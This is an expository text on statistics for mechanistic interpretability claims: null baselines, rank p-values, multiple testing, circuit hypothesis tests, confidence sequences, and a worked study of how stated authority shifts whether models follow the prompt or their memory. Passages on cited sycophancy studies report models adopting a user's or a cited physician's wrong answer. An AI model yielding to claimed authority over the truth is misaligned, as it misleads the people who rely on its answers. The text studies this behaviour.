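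Researchers sometimes use a z-score instead, which is the target's distance from the controls' mean in standard deviations. This can mislead when the null distribution is lopsided. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles from collisions. A circuit of six heads scored 0.953 on a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1. Random sets of six heads averaged 0.869, with a standard deviation of 0.125, so the circuit was 0.67 standard deviations above the mean. If the null distribution were normal, that would give p = 0.25. But some random sets scored below 0.65, which inflated the standard deviation, and only 8 of 200 matched or beat the circuit. The rank p-value is 9 ÷ 201, or 0.045. The paper therefore reports the percentile, and describes the circuit as better than typical sets but not unique.

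### Exchangeability

The rank p-value assumes that the target and the controls are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that swapping the target with any control would not change the joint distribution of their fractions. This assumption fails if the researcher optimised the target but drew the controls at random, or took the target from a late layer and the controls from all layers. It also fails if the target's fraction comes from 1,000 prompts and each control's from 50, because the controls' fractions then have more sampling noise. In such cases, a small p-value shows that the target differs from the controls, but the difference may be unrelated to the claimed property.

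Random directions and shuffled labels satisfy the assumption for different reasons, a distinction that *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) explains. Random directions are independent draws from a distribution that the researcher specifies. Shuffled labellings all reuse the same activations, so their results are not independent. The shuffled-label test still works because, if the labels are unrelated to the activations, the real labelling is itself a random draw from the set of all labellings. If the researcher uses only shuffles that are balanced between truly high and truly low examples, the real labelling is not in that set, so the p-value is no longer exact.

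### Distance from the best control

A rank p-value doesn't measure how far the target exceeds the controls. A target at 57% has the same p-value whether the best control reached 4% or 56%, so researchers often report the gap between the target and the best control as a difference or a ratio. In his study of redefined words, Wang compared patches from the matching prompt with 50 mismatched controls per model. The matched patches recovered roughly the whole effect, and the highest control was below zero in every model. The rank p-value would be 1 ÷ 51, or 0.02, for each model, regardless of the size of the gap.

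The difference between a fraction and its control is usually safer to report than their ratio, because the ratio can change greatly when the control is close to zero. Shih and colleagues' fitted directions closed 57% of the gap and the best control closed 4%, a ratio of about 14. If that control had closed 0.4%, the ratio would have been about 140, but the difference would have grown only from 53 to 56.6 percentage points. A ratio would be meaningless for Wang's controls because their values were negative.

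Both measures also depend on the number of controls, because the best of 1,000 tends to score higher than the best of eight. The rank p-value accounts for this. A single control is a particularly weak standard. Wessel attributes an effect to the proposed circuit only if the circuit beats a random set of the same number of heads, among other conditions. With one random set, an irrelevant circuit that is exchangeable with that set would meet this condition half the time.

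### Selection

The rank p-value is valid for one mediator chosen in advance. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so if a researcher tests them all and none has the claimed property, about seven will still exceed the 95th percentile of the null distribution. Picking the best head and using the other 143 as controls is worse, because the chosen head always ranks first and the p-value is always 1 ÷ 144, or about 0.007.

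Selecting the head with the highest estimate also inflates its estimated fraction. If all 144 heads had no effect and their estimates had independent errors with a standard error of one percentage point, the highest estimate would still average about 2.6%. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) reviews remedies, including setting aside part of the data for the final estimate and computing intervals that account for how the winner was chosen.

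#### New prompts

The simplest remedy is to choose the mediator on one set of prompts and measure it on another. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) does this for circuits. It uses the same test on unseen prompts for every candidate circuit and for the previously published one, and keeps that test fixed when it changes the search metric.

Testing the chosen head on new prompts removes the part of its score that came from a lucky sample of prompts, but the head was still selected for its high score rather than at random. If irrelevant heads truly mediate anywhere from 0% to 10% of an effect, a search will find one near 10%, and it will still mediate nearly 10% on new prompts. The comparison with controls therefore has to account for the search as well.

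#### Correction for the number of tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 144 heads, the threshold becomes 0.05 ÷ 144, or about 0.00035, and a rank p-value can reach it only with at least 2,879 controls per head. The correction is also stricter than necessary when the heads' scores are correlated.

A max-statistic test usually needs far fewer null draws. For each draw, the researcher computes the scores of all the heads and keeps only the highest. The researcher then compares the highest real score with these maxima. If it exceeds all of them, 99 draws are enough for a p-value of 0.01.

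*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) applied both remedies to a search over 1,089 locations in Mistral-7B, including 1,024 heads. It measured how well the distances between demographic groups in the model's activations correlate with the differences between those groups' answers in real surveys. Such a correlation is not a mediated fraction, but it has the same selection problem. Robbani shuffled the group labels repeatedly and recorded the best head's correlation each time. The threshold that this correlation exceeded in 5% of shuffles ranged from 0.34 to 0.46 across six types of group, so a correlation of 0.4 could easily come from noise. The best real correlations passed this test for all six types.

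The estimates still shrank on held-out data. For groups defined by age and political party, the highest correlation fell from 0.74 to between 0.59 and 0.63. For groups defined by race and religion, it fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32, and the choice of head was nearly random. A significant maximum therefore doesn't mean that the reported size is right or that the selected head is the best one.

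In the patching part of the study, each type of group had 12 pairs of donor and recipient groups, with 20 questions per pair. Robbani treated the pairs as the independent units because questions within a pair share the same two group identities. Robbani built the null distribution by reversing the signs of the pairs' effects in all 4,096 possible ways and taking the maximum over 32 layers each time. The clearest effect (p = 0.002) was in one of the types where the correlation with survey answers was weakest. In the type with the strongest correlation, no effect remained significant after the correction for testing 32 layers.

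#### Repeating the search

A max-statistic test repeats a simple search, picking the highest score, in every null draw. Researchers can repeat more complicated searches and fits in the same way, as in the randomised-network test that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes. The test controls the false-positive rate for any number of draws, and twenty draws allow a p-value as low as 0.048. More draws give finer p-values, but a researcher with an expensive search doesn't need thousands.

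These practices are not yet standard in interpretability. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, lists multiple-testing methods for circuits among the contributions that statisticians could still make.

### Tests for whole circuits

An early attempt to put circuit claims on this footing came from Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They defined a circuit as a set of connections between heads and MLPs, and tested six published ones:

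- two Tracr programs with known circuits, one that reverses a sequence and one that computes the proportion of "x" tokens
- an induction circuit in a two-layer model, which continues a repeated sequence
- a docstring circuit in a four-layer model, which predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function
- the indirect-object and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small

#### The idealised tests

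Three strict tests describe what a perfect circuit would do.

The *equivalence* test checks whether the circuit outscores the full model about as often as the model outscores it on random prompts. The null hypothesis is that the circuit outscores the model on 40% to 60% of prompts. The four circuits from trained models did so on 3% (induction), 7% (greater-than), 10% (docstring) and 24% (indirect object) of prompts, so all four failed.

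Under the *independence* criterion, the remaining network's score should be statistically unrelated to the full model's once the circuit is disabled. Shi and colleagues measured the dependence between the two scores and compared it with the values obtained after shuffling the full model's scores across prompts. The induction circuit passed, with a p-value of 0.67. The indirect-object and docstring circuits failed, with p-values of 0.01, as did the greater-than circuit, with a reported p-value of 0.000. That last value may be exactly zero rather than rounded to zero, because Shi and colleagues' algorithm computes b ÷ m, the formula that Phipson and Smyth warn against.

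*Minimality* means that removing any connection from the circuit should change the score. To estimate how much removing a useless connection would change it, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit and then removed one of the new connections, repeating this 1,000 to 10,000 times per circuit. A connection in the original circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it does not change the score significantly more than these removals did, after a Bonferroni correction for the number of connections tested.

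| Test | Tracr (both) | Induction | Indirect object | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

The docstring entry is unclear because the paper's results summary marks the circuit as minimal, while its appendix states that fewer than half of the connections differ significantly from the random ones.

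In the first two tests, a circuit passes when the data fail to reject the null hypothesis. A small sample makes passing easier, so a pass is weak evidence unless the test could have detected a realistic failure. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study this.

The greater-than and indirect-object circuits both failed the minimality test. Removing about half of the greater-than circuit's connections, or about a fifth of the indirect-object circuit's, had little effect on how closely the circuit matched the model.

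#### The flexible tests

No circuit from a trained model passed all three idealised tests, so Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with random ones. They built each random circuit by following random paths from the embeddings to the output until the circuit had enough connections.

Their sufficiency test assesses whether the circuit matches the full model's scores more closely than at least 90% of random circuits do. In a comparison with 100 random circuits, a circuit whose true win rate is exactly 90% would win 95 or more times with probability 5.8%, and 96 or more times with probability 2.4%. The circuit therefore needs at least 96 wins to establish the claim at the 5% level.

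With 100 controls, the rank test also requires 96 wins, since 4 losses give a p-value of 5 ÷ 101, or 0.0495, but the two thresholds differ for other numbers of controls. With 1,000 random circuits, the rank test requires 951 wins, while the sufficiency test requires only about 916 because it tests whether the true win rate exceeds 90%. A circuit with 920 wins would pass the sufficiency test but fail the rank test, with a p-value of 0.08. Neither result would be wrong, but readers need to know which one a paper reports.

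The test is harder to pass when the random circuits are larger. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits with 30% of the model's connections, and the indirect-object and greater-than circuits beat even those with 90%. Beating a large random circuit is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the random circuit can still lack something essential. If each connection had an independent 90% chance of inclusion, a random circuit would contain all of a given 50 connections only 0.5% of the time. Shi and colleagues therefore also calculated how often the random circuits contained the whole proposed circuit. If the proposed circuit were exactly right, a random one should match it about that often. The induction circuit came closer to this ideal than the docstring circuit, although the two had looked alike in the simpler comparison.

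Their second flexible test, for partial necessity, compares the damage from disabling the circuit with the damage from disabling a random circuit of the same size. The verdict depends on where the random circuits come from:

| Source of the random circuits | Induction | Indirect object | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connections outside the proposed circuit | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
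| The whole model | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

A random circuit drawn from the whole model can include some of the proposed circuit's connections. If disabling any one of those connections breaks the behaviour, disabling such a random circuit does as much damage as disabling the proposed one. The first row supports the claim that the docstring circuit matters more than the rest of the model. The second row is evidence against the stronger claim that disabling the circuit does more damage than disabling an arbitrary set of connections of the same size.

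Shi and colleagues found that, on the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, replacing the whole model's activations with corrupted ones did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. This is the same non-monotonic pattern as with the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. In their tests, the pattern disappeared when they used zeros instead of corrupted activations. They conclude that knockout damage is not enough to judge a circuit.

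Their overall conclusion that these circuits are imperfect but far from random seems fair. However, only the published circuits came from deliberate searches, so the comparison can't show that the same search would have done worse in a model without the mechanism.

#### Work since 2024

Repeating the search in randomised networks, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends, would fill that gap. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares circuits found by different but defensible analyses of one task in one model with 144 heads and 12 MLPs. At a fixed size, these circuits differed less from one another (instability 0.27) than random circuits did (0.42), so they clearly contain information about the model. But they scored only 0.015 on a measure of whether they function alike, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A circuit can therefore beat a random baseline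 even when an equally reasonable analysis would have produced one that works differently.

### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Researchers still need good intervals when they have a null distribution. In July 2026, Asiaee published a method for experiments that researchers monitor as they run. It gives a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true mean, however often the researcher checks.

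The simplest version divides the 5% error allowance among all possible checks. The check after n prompt pairs receives 6 ÷ (π²n²) of the allowance, and these shares add up to one. Under this scheme, the 5-point margin requires about 4,170 pairs if the interval must hold at every check, compared with 738 for a fixed sample.

A second version is based on betting. For each candidate value of the mean, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets on every new score at odds that would be fair if the candidate were correct. After each score, the gambler's capital is multiplied by

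1 + λ × (score − candidate mean)

where λ is the stake, chosen before seeing the score. If the candidate is correct, the capital has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. The interval contains every candidate against which the gambler still has less than 20. When the scores vary little, the capital grows quickly against wrong candidates, so the interval narrows quickly.

Asiaee tested the guarantee with 500 runs per setting. In some runs, he checked the interval every 10 samples and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The simple intervals contained the true value in every run. The betting intervals contained it in 93% to 100% of runs, which met or exceeded the guaranteed rate in every setting.

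Asiaee then applied both versions to the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, restoring sets of heads in the corrupted run and measuring the clipped denoising fraction on up to 2,000 prompt pairs. The table shows how many pairs it took to establish that the mean was at least 90% or 95%.

| Heads restored | Mean fraction | 90%, simple | 90%, betting | 95%, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.4% | over 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
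| 7 | 95.9% | over 2,000 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 97.0% | 1,973 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 97.1% | 1,954 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 97.2% | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

After 2,000 pairs, the margin was 7 percentage points for the simple version and 0.5 for the betting version. These results are precise, but the experiment includes no random sets of heads, so its certificates would look the same if any three heads recovered 96% of the effect. Other measurements rule that out for this task, since the smallest set consists of three name movers and many other heads have pure indirect effects close to zero. For a behaviour that nobody has mapped, the interval alone could not rule it out.

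The method can also correct for a search by dividing the allowed error probability among the candidates. Covering all 144 heads at once raises the fixed sample size needed for a 5-point margin from 738 pairs to 1,732. This correction protects each interval against the winner's curse, but it doesn't compare the winning head with a null distribution.

The researcher can also sample suspected failures more often and reweight the scores so that the mean still reflects the original mix. In tests on a small image classifier, this didn't save time. A sampler that learned from past failures needed a median of 118 samples to show that a poor explanation scored below 70%, compared with 88 for ordinary sampling. Certifying a good explanation took 3,800 samples with the learning sampler and 1,217 with ordinary sampling.

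### Why subtracting the null mean is not a correction

Subtracting the controls' average fraction from the mediator's gives the fraction specific to the claimed feature only if the mediator's effect is the sum of a specific part and a nonspecific part, and the nonspecific part equals the average control's effect. There is no reason to expect this in a nonlinear network. If a mediator has a fraction of 40% and its controls average 10%, the feature might produce the full 40% whether or not the patch also disturbs the model in the way the controls do. Reporting 30% would then leave out 10 percentage points that belong to the feature.

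The null mean also depends on the type of control. The mean for random pushes is near zero even when individual pushes have large effects, so subtracting it changes little. Directions fitted to shuffled labels can contain part of the real direction, so subtracting their mean can remove some of the effect the researcher wants to keep. Wang's mismatched patches averaged −416% recovery in one model, and subtracting that from the matched recovery would give a "corrected" fraction above 500%.

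Rescaling the fraction by its null mean doesn't help. The formula (fraction − null mean) ÷ (1 − null mean), modeled on the correction of test scores for guessing, turns a fraction of 40% with a null mean of 10% into 33%. It assumes that a perfect mediator would score exactly 100%, which is false when paths oppose each other or a fitted direction overshoots.

Subtraction is reasonable if the result is presented as a contrast. For each prompt pair, *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) subtracts the effect of each of five random vectors from that of a steering vector, then divides the mean difference by its standard deviation across pairs. The paper calls the result an index for comparison with random perturbations of the same size. The equivalent for a mediated fraction is to report the original 40%, the spread of the controls and the difference of 30 percentage points, without calling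 that difference a share of the total effect.

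## A study worked through: how stated authority changes which source a model follows

A prompt sometimes contradicts what a model learned in training. If the prompt claims that grass is purple and then asks what colour grass is, the model can answer from the prompt (the "context") or from its weights ("memory"). In a September 2026 preprint, Shih and colleagues use most of the methods described so far to study how this choice changes when the prompt states the claim with more or less authority.

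In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) had already fine-tuned models to obey instructions such as "Ignore the context" and found a single direction that switched them between the context and their prior knowledge. The direction also worked in versions of the models without this fine-tuning. But being able to switch the source by editing along this direction doesn't show that variation along it determines the source in an unedited run.

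### The prompts

The two prompts in each pair make the same false claim with different levels of authority. The high-authority prompt contains "The grass is definitely purple", and the low-authority prompt contains "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple". Both end with "Answer: The grass is". The model counts as following the context if the claimed colour has the highest logit among 12 colours. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B followed the context on 90% of the high-authority prompts and 14% of the low-authority ones, so the total effect of authority, which the paper calls the authority gap, was 76 percentage points.

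Other prompts varied the credibility of the source, the cited evidence or the degree of consensus, and a direction estimated from one kind of cue also steered the model on prompts that used the others. The speaker's confidence was an exception, because replacing "I might be wrong" with "I am certain" changed Qwen's answers by only about one percentage point. That left almost no effect to mediate, and Shih and colleagues used this cue as a null baseline.

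Two other studies suggest that models respond more to a third party's authority than to the speaker's, although the studies' prompts also differ in other ways. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, varied the user's claimed expertise from beginner to professor. In each of the seven models tested, this changed the rate of adopting the user's wrong answer by at most 4.4 points. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, attributed a wrong answer to another person. Attributing it to a board-certified physician reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on medical questions to 15%, but attributing the same answer to a first-year medical student had almost no effect.

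### Directions from prompts without a conflict

Shih and colleagues estimated the authority direction from a separate set of prompts, in which the claim was true, with 200 prompts at each level of authority. At each layer, the direction is the difference between the mean residual stream activations for the authority levels, taken at the last token.

A difference of means on the conflict prompts would have mixed authority with the model's choice of answer, because the model usually answers "purple" under high authority and "green" under low authority. Prompts where the claim is true avoid this problem because the answer is the same at both authority levels.

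Steering along this direction at layer 21 changed how often the model followed the context. Adding four times the difference of means on low-authority prompts raised the rate from 14% to 76%, and subtracting three times the difference on high-authority prompts lowered it from 90% to 6%. The claimed colour gained more than any other on 76% of examples, so the vector does not simply boost one particular colour.

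However, these vectors are three to four times as long as the average natural difference, so the model might respond to them even if it doesn't normally use that direction. Two of the same researchers reported an extreme case in an earlier paper, *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026). Its steering vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model. They changed the models' answers at those lengths but had little effect at the natural length.

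### Swaps at eight layers

The main experiment therefore swaps values that occur naturally. For each conflict pair, Shih and colleagues copied each prompt's coordinate along the authority direction into the model's run on the other prompt.

A swap at one layer had only a small effect, so they repeated it at eight layers within the same run. They used the even layers from 10 to 24 in Qwen and Llama, and from 12 to 26 in OLMo. The model recomputes its activations after each swap, and the next swap overwrites the coordinate again. The mediator is therefore a set of eight coordinates, and the result doesn't show how much each one contributes. They chose the layers using Qwen2.5-7B, which may have favored that model over the other two.

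The paper reports gap closure, which is the sum of the denoising and noising fractions and reaches 200% if both swaps work perfectly. The last column of the table shows half that sum.

| Model | Gap closure | 95% interval | Average of the two fractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 61% to 75% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 48% to 64% | 28% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 30% | 25% to 37% | 15% |

The abstract describes these results as reproducing 30–68% of the shift that authority causes, which is only 15–34% on the averaged scale. The intervals are also probably too narrow, because they were computed as if pairs about the same 36 subjects were independent.

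### Each model against each control

Swapping along random directions had almost no effect. As shown earlier, a direction can easily have a larger effect than random ones in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the comparison with stronger controls matters more.

Shih and colleagues used two controls. Their "covariance-matched" control is the difference between two real activations, and their "matched-spectrum" control is what the section on null baselines called covariance-matched. They removed the authority direction from both. The table shows how many times larger the real effect was than the strongest control's.

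| Model | Covariance-matched | Matched-spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18 in the paper's table, 7.1 from the values in its text | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.2 | "marginal" |

The two figures for Qwen are inconsistent. The text gives an averaged fraction of 0.35 for the authority direction and a maximum of 0.049 for the covariance-matched controls, a ratio of 7.1. Dividing by the controls' mean of 0.017 gives 20.6, so confusing the mean with the maximum would not produce exactly 18. The 0.35 is also slightly more than half of 68%. The smaller margin is safer to quote and still clearly separates the authority direction from its controls. The paper also reports p = 0.015 against the matched-spectrum controls. If this is a rank p-value and no control reached the target, there were about 65 draws.

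The evidence is much weaker in Llama. A margin of 1.2 means that if the averaged fraction is 28% for the authority direction, it is about 23% for the best matched-spectrum control. The abstract's statement that matched controls "reproduce almost none" of the shift is therefore true of Qwen but not of Llama. The 15% in OLMo has the same problem.

The high-scoring controls may carry part of the authority signal, or they may influence the answer for reasons unrelated to authority. The ratios are consistent with either explanation.

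### More coordinates, tested on new facts

If authority affects several directions, swapping more of them should reproduce more of the gap. Shih and colleagues tested this in Qwen by fitting subspaces of one to four dimensions at each of the eight layers, using the 36 subjects. They looked at 24 subjects they had set aside only after the fitting was done.

The first direction was again the difference of means from prompts with true claims. The others came from the conflict prompts. They computed the difference between the two activations in each training pair, subtracted the average difference, and took the principal components of what remained. They then made these components perpendicular to the first direction and to one another.

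On the new subjects, the authority gap was 89 percentage points. This time the paper reports the average of the two mediated fractions rather than their sum:

| Coordinates swapped at each layer | Average of the two fractions | As gap closure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.326 | 65% |
| 2 | 0.691 | 138% |
| 3 | 0.755 | 151% |
| 4 | 0.836 | 167% |

The first row supports the original result. The 68% came from the same subjects that Shih and colleagues had used to estimate the directions, and the figure is almost the same on new subjects.

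Adding the second coordinate doubles the effect, but larger subspaces usually have larger effects. *Emergent Structured Representations*, a study of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, gives an example.

In that 2026 study, patching restored steadily more of the model's performance as the subspace grew from 64 to 2,048 dimensions. This increase is evidence about authority only if subspaces of the same size, found without the authority labels, restore less.

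Here they did not. Shih and colleagues randomly reassigned the high and low labels among prompts about the same colour, paired the prompts again across subjects, and refitted the subspaces 99 times. With two coordinates, all 99 shuffled subspaces matched or beat the real one. With four, 66 did. The rank p-values are

two coordinates: p = (1 + 99) ÷ (1 + 99) = 1.00

four coordinates: p = (1 + 66) ÷ (1 + 99) = 0.67

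To reach the 5% level, the real subspace could have lost to at most four of the 99.

A second control kept the first direction and randomly rotated the other three within the four-dimensional subspace. The real two-coordinate subspace scored 0.095 below the 95th percentile of these controls (interval 0.061 to 0.131), so there is no reason to single out the second direction.

A p-value of 1.00 is odd because a real subspace drawn from the same distribution as the shuffled ones would come last of 100 only 1% of the time. The shuffled subspaces must have had some advantage, possibly from the new pairing. A real pair contains two versions of one prompt, but a shuffled pair combines different subjects, so the fitted directions can follow larger differences, including differences between the models' likely answers. Swapping coordinates that encode the answer would change the output without involving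 authority. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) reports a comparable mismatch in its shuffled-label controls, whose training sets linked many more pairs of answer options than the real training set did.

In Qwen, the single authority direction clearly beat its covariance-matched controls, but the larger subspaces failed the shuffled-label test. Shih and colleagues correctly conclude that the added coordinates affect the choice of source on new subjects, but that this effect is not specific to correctly labelled authority. The 84% is therefore not a valid estimate of the share of the effect that a representation of authority mediates, though the narrower result for the first direction still holds.

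### From colours to materials

Shih and colleagues also tested whether the directions work on other facts. They built a second task from 132 objects made of 12 materials, using 48 objects to estimate material directions and the other 84 for testing. Authority changed Qwen's answers about the test objects by 56 percentage points. All the swaps in the next table copy values between prompts of the task being tested, so only the origin of the direction varies.

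| Task under test | Directions from the same task | Directions from the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | 57.4% | 8.5% |
| Colours | 73.6% | 21.4% |

These are gap closures, so the average fractions are half as large. (The 73.6% for colours and the 68% come from separate runs.) On materials, the colour directions closed barely more of the gap than the strongest of eight controls, which closed 4.3% (interval for the difference: 0 to 10.3 points). On colours, the material directions closed 19.9 points more than their strongest control (interval: 11.9 to 27.1). So some of the effect transfers, but less than half.

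Shih and colleagues warn that they cannot attribute the loss solely to the change of task, because they used different prompts to estimate each task's directions. They also tested colour on the same subjects they had used for estimation, which could favour the colour directions in that test.

Steering studies can give more optimistic results. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports a direction that generalises across datasets of conflicts between context and memory. Steering with it raised the share of answers from memory from 15.9% to 86.5% on one dataset and from 36.0% to 54.4% on another. But steering strength is adjustable, unlike the size of a swap. Specificity is a concern here too, since steering with a direction built from contexts that agreed with the answer brought the share to 72.6% on the first dataset.

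#### Moving the values instead of the direction

In a further experiment, Shih and colleagues kept the material directions but inserted values measured on colour prompts. They first fitted a straight line at each layer to convert colour coordinates to the scale of material coordinates.

| Values inserted along the material directions | Gap closure |
|---|---|
| Individual colour prompts, converted | 68.4% |
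| Individual colour prompts, unconverted | 76.3% |
| Average colour values, converted | 70.2% |
| Average material values | 76.6% |
| Colour values with the authority assignment broken | 7.7% |

The conversion didn't help, and individual values did no better than averages. The effect depends on whether the value is typical of high or low authority. Joswin and colleagues found the opposite with whole vectors. Adding the change that the physician's hint produced on a particular question back to that question's activations flipped 63% to 82% of answers, but adding the average change over all questions flipped at most 7%, no more than a random vector did. Both results can be right, because averaging whole vectors loses whatever is specific to each question, while a swap changes the activations along only one direction and leaves the question-specific information elsewhere intact.

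The published probabilities allow the two swaps to be separated. Before the swaps, the context's answer had an average probability of 0.600 under high authority and 0.029 under low authority. Inserting converted low-authority values reduced the first to 0.349, and inserting high-authority values raised the second to 0.173. As shares of the difference,

low-authority values in high-authority prompts: (0.600 − 0.349) ÷ (0.600 − 0.029) = 44%

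high-authority values in low-authority prompts: (0.173 − 0.029) ÷ (0.600 − 0.029) = 25%

With the high-authority prompt as the clean one, the 44% comes from noising and the 25% from denoising, so removing the signal of authority was considerably easier than creating it. The two sum to 69%, close to the gap closure based on chosen answers.

Shih and colleagues accurately describe the result as a transfer of authority values between tasks, but it does not show that the two tasks share a representation. Each inserted value is a single number per layer, and the material direction determines its effect. The experiment shows that the colour coordinates separate high from low authority on a usable scale. The 8.5% in the previous experiment suggests that the tasks mostly do not share a direction. The comparisons also came from a large set that the researchers examined after seeing the first result,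 on objects they had already tested.

### States and countries

The last experiment tests whether a direction can represent authority without influencing the answer. Shih and colleagues prepared 12 variants of a task with facts about places. Only two, one about states and one about countries, met their requirements that the model recall the facts and that authority change its answers enough. They estimated an authority direction on one variant and applied it to the other, swapping at each of Qwen's 28 layers in turn.

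The coordinate along the borrowed direction separated high-authority from low-authority prompts almost perfectly. A randomly chosen high-authority prompt had a higher coordinate than a randomly chosen low-authority one with probability between 0.995 and 1. Yet the swaps had very little effect. The largest effect at any layer was 0.014 on countries and 0.038 on states, compared with authority gaps of 0.454 and 0.492, and these maxima were the best of 28 attempts.

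The effect may be weak partly because each swap covered only one layer. The words that convey authority are still in the prompt, and attention heads in later layers can copy the information to the last token again. On colours, too, a single swap had a much smaller effect than eight swaps. The weak result therefore rules out a strong effect at any one layer, but the same direction could still have an effect across several layers.

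A change of wording provides clearer evidence that a model can still encode authority while relying on it less in its answers. Shih and colleagues added redundant statements to the prompts that identified each place with itself and told the model to output each candidate answer unchanged. The facts and the correct answers stayed the same, but the authority gap fell from 0.454 to 0.120 on countries and from 0.492 to 0.065 on states. Their measure of how much of the authority encoding remained was still 0.92 and 0.90, meaning the model's activations distinguished high from low authority nearly as well as before.

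## What a mediated fraction shows about mechanism

In the authority study, the four-coordinate subspaces had a much higher mediated fraction than the single authority direction. But they failed the shuffled-label test, so they were weaker evidence that Qwen2.5-7B uses a representation of authority. How strongly a high fraction supports a claim depends on the claim, and researchers use it to support at least six different ones, which the table lists roughly from weakest to strongest.

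| Claim about the part | Evidence needed besides a high fraction |
|---|---|
| It can influence the behaviour | The researcher set its value, and the total effect is clearly different from zero |
| Its natural variation contributes to the behaviour | Copying the whole activation at the same location also has an effect |
| The behaviour depends on it | Noising, with and without the parts that might compensate |
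| It carries the named concept | Matched controls fail, and the effect survives when correlated features vary separately |
| It is the only route | A search for other routes, including routes that appear after the part is disabled |
| Its algorithm is understood | Correct predictions of interventions on which rival algorithms disagree |

### Influence and natural variation

If a researcher overwrites part of a model and the output changes by more than sampling noise, that part can influence the output. But the mediated fraction can be high even for a part that has no influence. In the regression example, confidence had a mediated fraction of 75% even though changing it would not have changed the outcome. Patching can also give a misleadingly high fraction when the total effect is close to zero, because dividing noise by a tiny total can give a large number.

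A component that influences the output in a patched run may contribute nothing in an ordinary run. In the toy example of the subspace illusion, the diagonal direction has a mediated fraction of 50% even though the whole effect bypasses the component.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make a similar point about steering. A vector that reliably makes a model refuse requests lets researchers control refusals, but it doesn't show that the model has an internal variable for refusal, because the vector may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut the model doesn't normally use. They would want to see the vector work on other kinds of prompts and leave unrelated behaviour unchanged.

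### Dependence and self-repair

Denoising can't show that a behaviour depends on a component, because other components may compensate when it is removed, as backup heads do for the name-mover head L9H9.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a larger model and on a different task. They gave a model with 7 billion parameters 1,209 factual prompts, such as one that asks for the sport Honus Wagner played. They then measured the importance of every attention block and MLP in two ways:

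- its direct contribution to the logit of the model's preferred answer, which they calculated by applying the model's final conversion into logits to that block's output alone
- the fall in the same logit after they replaced the block's output with outputs from 15 other prompts

For most prompts and layers, replacing a block lowered the logit of the preferred answer by less than the block's direct contribution. The fall should have been at least that large, because replacing a block removes its direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers. McGrath and colleagues therefore remeasured the direct contributions of the later blocks after each replacement. In their examples, the attention block in layer 20 contributed more once they had replaced an earlier one, which they named the Hydra effect. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the preferred answer's logit, also lowered it less after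 the replacement.

In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the attention block's direct contribution and the compensation for its loss explained 92% of the variance, with larger contributions receiving more compensation. McGrath and colleagues warn against treating a weak ablation effect as a sign that a component is unimportant. Wang and colleagues had suspected from GPT-2 small that dropout causes self-repair, but this model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

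#### Dormant backups or standing opposition

Later researchers disagree about what the compensating parts do in the intact model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* treats them as dormant backups. Removing the three name mover heads in GPT-2 small lowers a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28, but removing them together with the eight backup heads lowers it by 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects.

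To find backups, the paper's method measures the effect of zeroing each head, once with the name movers working and once with them disabled, and ranks the heads by how much the effect increases. This ranking scored 0.94 out of 1 at identifying the known backups, compared with 0.60 for ranking heads by their effect in the intact model. The score fell to 0.40 when the researchers instead disabled other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths. The increase therefore depends on which heads are disabled, rather than on a general disturbance.

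Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that in the intact model, the compensating parts already oppose the part that the researcher later removes. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model they identified a "core" of one or two neurons, which they report carries 53% to 57% of the total effect. Their formula adds the changes from swapping the core's activation in both directions, so these figures are gap closures. The two mediated fractions average about 26% to 28%.

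They then varied the core's activation in steps and measured how much each of 81 later parts contributed to the right verdict. Let λ be 1 when the core has its normal value, −1 when it has its value from the opposite statement, and 0 halfway between. For a part r, the proposed law is

contribution of r = own_r + γ_r λ

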